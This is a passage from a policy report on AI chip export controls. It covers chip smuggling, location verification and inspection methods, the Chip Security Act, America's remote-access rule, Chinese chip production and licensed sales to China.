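The MKS case showed that buyers can get licences with false papers, and BIS will have many more applications to check. India and Japan are not among the five countries, although C4ADS traced diverted chips through India and the Taiwanese prosecutors described a route through Japan. The exemption for American buyers could be a larger gap. Hao Global was a Texas shell company with almost no assets, and Gong's suppliers allegedly claimed to be buying for customers in the United States.

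## Can AI chips be traced after they are sold?

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium through material accounting. A plant's operator declares how much material it holds and records everything that enters or leaves. The operator periodically takes stock, and IAEA inspectors check whether the result equals the recorded opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments. They look into any difference. Between visits they rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras in housings that reveal tampering.

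Chips are easier to count than uranium. A plant that handles uranium as gas or powder has to weigh and sample it, always with some error, so a small shortfall may mean nothing. Chips are single objects with serial numbers, so they can be counted exactly. Advanced AI chips also hold a secret cryptographic key, which can identify a chip that is switched on much more reliably than a sticker can. Seals are less useful for chips, because a drum of uranium can stay shut for years but data-centre staff have to open servers to replace faulty parts.

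The main thing missing is the declared inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that American rules don't generally require foreign buyers to log the chips they hold. The exception is a scheme for approved data centres, whose operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Without an inventory, an inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell how many should be there.

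Accounting can also miss undeclared sites. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared ones, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret programme before 1991. The agency then began to draw on wider information about each country. Counting chips at declared data centres could likewise miss a hidden data centre, although a complete register would at least show that some chips had disappeared.

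### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten checks that could be in place within about a year. They rate a check's effectiveness as high if state-backed buyers, front companies and professional brokers would all find it hard to evade, medium if a sophisticated smuggler could get around it, and low if a moderately well-funded smuggler could do so alone. Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgement, since nobody has tested the checks against real smugglers. They don't rate cost separately, so the table's last column summarises their remarks on cost and burden.

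| Method | Effectiveness | Cost and burden |
|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Tracing every chip is impractical, but software can review a sample |
| On-site inspection | High | Labour-intensive and costly |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Cheaper than visits once installed |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Cheaper than visits, with no cameras to install |
| Random return requests | High | No travel, but embassies need secure storage and trained staff |
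| Signal timing | High | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Slow by hand, so sellers would use screening software |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | BIS must accredit auditors and review risky cases |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Little intrusion, but needs auditors with local knowledge |
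| Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | Medium | Auditors need the companies' logs and bills |

In a document check, an auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records, all of which smugglers can forge. Chips also become hard to trace once a foreign company resells them, because American auditors may have no access to its records. Document checks can mainly confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers, but many smuggled chips are diverted after a sale that looked lawful.

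On-site inspectors compare serial numbers with export records. Avellar and Grunewald draw on the Super Micro case, which involved alleged dummy servers, to recommend that inspectors confirm who their hosts are, look for tampered stickers and check that the machines work. Their high rating for inspections therefore assumes a more thorough visit than the ones in that case. The strongest test is to have a chip prove its identity with its key, but this takes longer.

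Video inspection has a nuclear precedent in the IAEA's cameras, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. But a company could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. This would be harder if each camera digitally signed its footage or was in view of another camera. An auditor could also direct a live tour, telling staff which rack to open or which code to hold up as they carry a camera through the building. A forger would then have to fake responses to unexpected instructions in real time.

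To make a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would interrupt the owner's work very little. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff already replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults.

A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of a customer's chips is missing, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In the Super Micro case, about a fifth of the servers by value allegedly went to China within a few weeks. If *f* is 0.2, ten requests have an 89 per cent chance of including a missing chip, and twenty have a 99 per cent chance. The same arithmetic applies to inspectors who switch on a random sample of machines.

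The 48-hour deadline is the weak point, because it leaves enough time to fly a chip from southern China to Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald would make owners use an established courier, but a smuggler could bring the chip to Singapore first and hand it to the courier there. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, ranks inspection by post below both physical visits and signal timing. That ranking seems right for a customer who has diverted a few chips and can fetch them back. A customer who has diverted thousands would find it much harder to keep up with repeated requests.

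### Checks on the customer

Sellers can also check customers before shipping chips. An enhanced check would collect the names of a buyer's owners and directors, the address of its data centre and its plans for the chips. Software would then compare the names with American sanctions lists and search company records for hidden links. The search can miss links if the records are incomplete, and a new shell company may have no suspicious history to find. The check also doesn't track the chips after the sale.

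An audit would check whether the seller had made these enquiries. This could make sellers more willing to investigate, because a company that avoided asking questions would fail. But the audit would rely on the seller to report which customers had bought enough chips to require a check, and a dishonest seller could leave some out. BIS could catch omissions by comparing the reports with licences and shipping records. It would also matter who chose the auditor, because the auditor in the Super Micro case was allegedly "friendly".

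The simplest check is whether an order makes sense for the customer's business. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Drug companies use AI, but an order of that size should have prompted questions. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method low, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose stated business needs thousands of chips. The tenth method, auditing how much computing cloud companies sell to each customer, concerns people who rent chips rather than smuggle them.

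BIS could not carry out many of these checks itself. The White House has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They want private auditors to do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

### How signal timing works

Signal timing, also known as ping-based or delay-based location verification, uses the chip's secret key and the speed of light:

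1. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is within 200 × *t*/2, or 100*t*, kilometres of the sender. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

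That is precise enough to show which side of some borders a chip is on. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of the Chinese island of Hainan, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. Vietnam would therefore need landmark servers close to its data centres. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

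*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends signal timing over satellite positioning because timing is harder to fake, although satellite positioning is far more precise. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but should not be able to make it look nearer, because the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it and no signal can travel faster than light.

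In practice the guarantee is weaker. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre lines to shorten response times. If the server assumed ordinary internet speeds when converting the delay into a distance, a faster line would make the chip look closer than it was. Using the physical limit on signal speed avoids this error but gives a wider circle. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so allowing for radio links would raise the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres. China would still lie outside a circle of that radius around Singapore.

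Timing fails altogether if an attacker controls the landmark server. It also fails if someone copies a chip's key, because a computer beside the server could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

Only a fast reply shows roughly where a chip is. A slow one could come from a chip in China or from a chip in Malaysia with a poor connection, and a chip that does not reply may be broken, disconnected, in transit or in storage. Regulators would therefore need to set a deadline for each chip to reply and send inspectors to owners who missed it.

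American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they considered likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can track chips in transit, before anyone installs them, but officials have to pick the right shipment, and a smuggler who finds a tracker can remove it.

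CSET supports a central timing system backed by physical inspections, though it says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip maker that ran them might have to report its own best customers.

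Verifying chips' locations would cost little compared with the trade in smuggled chips. The highest estimate for running the landmark servers for a year is $12.5 million, which would buy only 250 smuggled chips at $50,000 each. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", and physical inspections would add to it.

### What Nvidia has introduced

Researchers have built a basic version of signal timing for the H100. Nvidia then developed its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs. The company included the feature in Fleet Intelligence, optional software for data-centre operators that it introduced in 2025.

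On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate about smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require the use of Fleet Intelligence software by "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Customers will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would continue to visit customers after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement.

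The rule would apply to some of the buyers that matter most, since a neocloud can order thousands of chips without attracting attention. But Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than four times the number the tool covers. Nvidia also both runs the servers and sells the chips, the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

### The Chip Security Act

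The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The original Senate bill would have covered high-performance AI chips and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026.

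The House text of the Chip Security Act is less strict than talk of tracking every chip suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main terms, which give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must help show whether a chip has been diverted, and the department can choose between signal timing, periodic audits and other methods. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists company statements among the options. If the department accepted those statements, the law would add little, because smugglers already sign false declarations.

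Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the periodic audits would not have to be random. This is a good point because the Super Micro defendants allegedly used advance notice to prepare their dummies. She also objects to the timetable. The first version of the bill gave the department 180 days to impose the basic requirement. Under the committee's version, the department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027, and stronger ones might not start until late 2030.

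One useful provision of the Chip Security Act would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a barred country. With signal timing, the responsible company would then have to explain a slow or missing reply. Another provision would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

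By December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one, and the final wording could still change.

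### Backdoors and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its own tool now makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

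The dispute over backdoors is harder to settle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip and pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or remote "kill switches", and argued that adding them would give hackers and hostile governments something to exploit. A year later the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the Chip Security Act and two other bills on different grounds. Its spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

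The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that campaigns for the bill, replies that signal timing would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not show which models the chip was training or what data it was processing. The organisation adds that chip operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use and temperature.

This is a good answer about the signal itself, since a signed random number contains no customer data or shutdown command. But the feature may need an update to the chip's built-in software, and a foreign owner has to trust that later updates will not do more. That worry is reasonable, because the House text allows the Commerce Department to require stronger mechanisms later. It also applies to American chips in general, because their owners already run Nvidia's software. Having an independent operator run the servers and publishing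 a description of the code would reassure a data centre in Malaysia, though probably not the Chinese government.

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could lead to more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. A buyer that had to wait months for a licence might accept tracking to get its chips sooner.

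Another critique, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with links to China. Signal timing cannot distinguish between these users, but it could show that a chip had left Singapore, which BIS currently has no reliable way to know.

### Tracking chips from the factory

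The Chip Security Act would apply to chips that go abroad. Some smugglers allegedly bought chips inside the United States and then exported them under false labels. A chip that leaves this way might have no tracking mechanism and no entry in a register of exports. A register that tracked chips from the factory onward would include it, and the last recorded owner would have to explain where it had gone.

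Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international system for tracing AI chips, the Secure Chips Agreement. It would first give every leading AI chip a unique identity and record it in a register. The next phase would add random audits and a chain of custody, a record of each chip's successive holders. Later phases would build checks into the chips and use the system to help an international AI agency monitor training. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for AI.

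Tracing AI chips is more practical than tracing centrifuge parts would have been, because chip production is more concentrated. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A chip register could therefore begin with a few factories.

Avellar and Grunewald also want a central register, mainly to give BIS serial numbers to choose from for its return requests. The United States could set up the register alone for the chips its companies design, but it would depend on resellers and foreign governments to report later sales. The Secure Chips Agreement would give those governments a reason to cooperate, because they would lose access to new chips if they refused. It borrows this bargain from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear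 technology to states that accept inspection. However, the United States could bring in China on the same terms only by selling it the chips it now withholds.

Neither proposal would recover chips that smugglers have already dispersed. Sales records can show how many chips Nvidia made and who first bought them, so auditors could ask those buyers to account for every one. These audits would give a better estimate of how many chips are missing but would not locate them. A company that had bought smuggled chips in China would have no reason to register them or install software that reports their location.

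The IAEA faces a similar problem when a country opens an existing nuclear programme to inspection. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors used the operating records of its enrichment plants to check whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. They could do this because South Africa cooperated and the uranium had come from known plants. Smuggled chips, however, have passed through many resellers, some of whom kept false records or none.

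The missing chips will not wear out soon either. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, about 98 per cent would still work after five years, though chips in makeshift data centres may fail faster. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If training a model on the scale of GPT-5 takes 21,000 H100s for 90 days, as estimated earlier, that is enough to train about 30 such models at once.

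## What if the buyer rents, makes or lawfully buys computing power?

Chinese AI developers can get computing power without smuggling by renting chips in another country, buying chips made in China, or importing American ones under licence. Nuclear buyers had no good equivalent of renting. Power companies pay foreign plants to enrich uranium, but they receive reactor fuel and cannot quietly ask for weapon-grade material. A customer who rents chips, by contrast, can train whatever model it likes and download the result.

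### Renting chips abroad

In a typical rental, a cloud company in a country such as Malaysia buys the servers lawfully and installs them. Engineers in China then log in, run their programs and copy the finished model home over the internet.

American export law allowed foreign customers to rent computing power remotely for nearly eighteen years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. An export meant sending hardware, software or technical information abroad, and a customer who only used a distant machine received none of these. Holland & Knight (2026) report that, since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China. A Chinese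 laboratory therefore could not freely equip its own data centre in Malaysia with these chips, but it could still be the main customer of a data centre there that another company owned.

Renting may now give China more computing power than smuggling does. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, put China's rented foreign capacity that year at 1 million H100-equivalents and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000.

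### The November 2026 rule

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, who said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

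*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains when the rule applies. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same is true if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule also applies when a data centre later changes its customers, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

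"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between data centres that share resources, because the rule counts those together.

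At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take almost seven years to repeat the training of GPT-5, so the threshold keeps Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. It is less effective at keeping them from reaching a fixed level of ability. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, then by early 2027, the same 760 chips could train a model as capable as GPT-5 in 90 days. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would make the rule cover more ordinary customers.

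The rule controls chips rather than rental contracts, which limits what it can do about servers already in place. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but less serious for one that is content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may fight them in court.

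### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

Cloud companies and their lenders reacted before the deadline. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in about two weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis write in *No Red Flags* that suppliers and capital markets are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". Some of that business may return once companies know how easily BIS grants licences.

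SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them for users abroad. That would fit the rule's threshold because, although a training run needs thousands of chips working together, a company can serve users from many small, unconnected sites, each below the limit.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, roughly double the four-month gap of early 2026. The forecast came eight days after the rule took effect, and it also reflects other American measures, including a crackdown on the copying of American models. The first real evidence will come from models that Chinese companies train after February 2027.

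### What a cloud provider can check

The rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. A provider can make the same checks as a chip seller, and those checks will catch a Chinese company that rents in its own name. They are weaker against a new company in Singapore that rents 5,000 chips and passes the access on, because the provider sees only the name on the account. Finding out who owns a company can be hard even when it buys billions of dollars' worth of chips, as Megaspeed did.

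Unlike the seller of a pressure gauge, a provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and from which network addresses. Thousands of chips running one job for weeks are probably training a large model. But a customer can hide its location by routing its connection through another country, and the provider cannot tell from the pattern of use what the model is for. To find out, it would have to read the customer's data, which few customers would accept.

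Renting is also easier to stop than smuggling, because the provider can close the account. If a government learns about an illicit rental halfway through a training run, it can still prevent the rest of the run, whereas smuggled chips keep working after the smuggler is arrested. So it may be better for a suspect customer to rent from a cooperative provider than to buy chips through Hong Kong, provided somebody is watching the account.

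The rule does little to stop terrorists. It identifies customers by where their companies are headquartered, so it would not cover a small group that had a British company and needed 200 chips, both because the company is British and because the group needs so few chips.

### Why few companies can make advanced chips

A country that cannot buy or rent enough chips can try to make them. An AI chip consists of one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, packaged with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes most of the best dies. It needs extreme ultraviolet light machines to print the finest patterns on them, and only ASML makes those machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

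The United States has put controls on each of these stages. American rules keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment to its controls and extended its rules to more goods made outside the United States.

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, works with older printing machines and cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect that China won't have its own advanced printing machines until after 2030. For now, Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the binding constraint on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, although Huawei is shipping its own without saying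 who produces it.

### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

American rules have barred Huawei from using TSMC's factories since 2020. In October 2024, analysts who took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had been making a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

Huawei reportedly obtained more than two million dies this way. Its next processor, the 910C, joins two dies, so two million would be enough for a million 910Cs. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B, according to Epoch AI. Those chips would have needed about 2.4 million dies. If both figures are right, one false customer could have supplied most of the silicon in China's leading AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues,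 2025) still listed "die banks", or stockpiles, among Huawei's sources a year after the discovery.

Sihai Cheng used the same method to buy pressure gauges for Iran, with a believable company placing the order for somebody else. But TSMC had a better chance of noticing than the gauge maker, because a chip manufacturer receives the complete design and can see that it is for a large AI processor.

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways of showing otherwise. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the factory, which nuclear catch-all controls seldom did, and it is practical because so few factories can make these chips.

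### The Horinger data centre

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Working for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its computing power in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, because servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the units must remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them showed signs of operating, such as moving fans. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

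The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power, and Horinger will probably stay far behind it until at least 2028. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

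The comparison with Colossus 2 matters in a race to the frontier, but Horinger is already large if the concern is AI that reaches a fixed level of danger. If its chips worked together as well as H100s do, it could repeat the training of GPT-5 in a little over three weeks. Nanos and colleagues calculate that smuggling has brought China restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, over five times Horinger's capacity.

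### Is a chip factory harder to copy than a centrifuge workshop?

Advanced AI chips are far harder to make than basic centrifuges. According to Kemp, a small team with workshop tools could design a basic centrifuge, but no small team can build an extreme ultraviolet machine. China has money, engineers and a large electronics industry, and it still expects to need most of a decade. Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group has no realistic prospect of making advanced AI chips.

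China can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them, just as Libya could in principle have used more P1 centrifuges in place of P2s. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips to rival an Nvidia system of 72, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. This takes a lot of electricity, which China has, but also more dies and memory, which China is short of.

Equipment controls, like controls on the chips themselves, don't stop hardware delivered before a ban from working. SMIC makes Huawei's dies on equipment it received before a ban. The controls therefore limit how far China can improve, but they don't close its existing factories.

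### Licensed sales to China

The third route is to ask permission, and the answer has changed repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 restricted | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
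| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists | Tighter |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule takes effect | Looser |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect | Tighter |

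Under the H200 rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The Federal Register (2026) sets out the conditions. A seller must show that American customers will not go short, and its shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. A laboratory in the United States must also test every shipment, and a 25 per cent tariff would presumably apply to chips imported for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

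The cap on volume is loose. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could sell 200,000 to China. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so those 200,000 chips would have about two and a half times the computing power of Horinger.

There is a reasonable case for licensed sales, because BIS knows where licensed chips are supposed to be, and every licensed chip that replaces a smuggled one takes business from people who also sell to the Chinese armed forces. But Chinese companies have not always wanted licensed chips. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, because they no longer trust the supply.

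### The cost of changing course

The affiliates rule was meant to stop restricted companies from buying through subsidiaries that no list mentions. Karl Lee, the missile-parts dealer, kept ahead of American sanctions in a similar way for years. After six weeks, Washington suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending the export controls on rare earths it had announced in October 2025, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes. The minerals were valuable to American industry, so the trade may have been worth it. But, like the reported H20 deal, it showed other governments that Washington was willing to bargain over its export controls.

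Other governments do much of the enforcement, and this has drawbacks for them. A Malaysian minister who orders customs officers to hold up servers annoys China and local data-centre owners. He will be less willing to do so if Washington may license the same chips a few months later. Dutch and Korean companies that gave up Chinese orders at American request also complain about such reversals. Washington similarly damaged its own nuclear policy by tolerating Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s.

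Frequent rule changes also make prosecutions look arbitrary. The owner of Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling chips that included the H200. Two months later, the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The plea was sound, but a judge in another country might wonder how dangerous the chips were.

The AI Diffusion Rule caused a different kind of confusion. The Commerce Department abandoned it by press release in May 2025 (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026) but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to guess which parts still applied. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, but thinks a mixture of the two, like the one that produced the table above, is more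 likely.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, told the company's 2025 conference that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence. In May 2026 the company announced a way of stacking circuits vertically that it expects will match the performance of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. Shares in SMIC rose nearly 19 per cent on the news, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Hart also describes a reported plan by the AI company DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, and $532 billion of planned Chinese investment in computing over five years.

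This is good evidence that China is trying harder, but the controls still seem to be limiting its output. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that its main chip for the year is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output would therefore have roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in 2030, partly because Nvidia should be stacking its own circuits by 2028, two years before Huawei does so in its AI chips.

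CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar conclusion from the two companies' published plans. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025 and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chip was also weaker than the one before it, which would make sense if the earlier chips were faster because they used TSMC's dies and the new one has to use SMIC's. Huawei would have had little need for the dies ordered through Sophgo if Chinese factories could have made equally good ones in the same numbers.

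So the controls probably both increase Chinese effort and reduce Chinese computing power, at least until the early 2030s. After that, the effort may succeed. Kemp and Salisbury both warned that a state that learns to make its own goods no longer depends on suppliers who can refuse it, and a China with its own chip-printing machines could sell AI chips to countries the United States wants to deny them to. Relaxing the controls now would not reliably prevent this, since Chinese buyers already distrust American supply and Beijing is paying for an alternative either way.

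CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued that the controls could still work if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to American chips. By December 2026 the United States had done much better at holding back Huawei and SMIC than at preventing smuggling. A few more years of Chinese weakness in chip-making help the United States most if smugglers and cloud companies aren't supplying the computing power that Chinese factories can't.

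## Can the theft or copying of AI models be stopped?

The closest nuclear parallel to a stolen AI model is a set of warhead designs on the computers of the Swiss engineers Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs, who worked for A. Q. Khan. Urs was the consultant who took back the drawings at Khan's Malaysian factory.

### The designs on the Tinners' computers

Swiss investigators seized the Tinner family's computers and papers in 2004. The files were encrypted, but the investigators eventually found warhead designs that were more compact and advanced than the one Libya had bought, according to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008). A compact warhead is easier to fit on a missile. The CIA had been paying the Tinners for information about Khan's network since 2003, but the family apparently never mentioned these designs.

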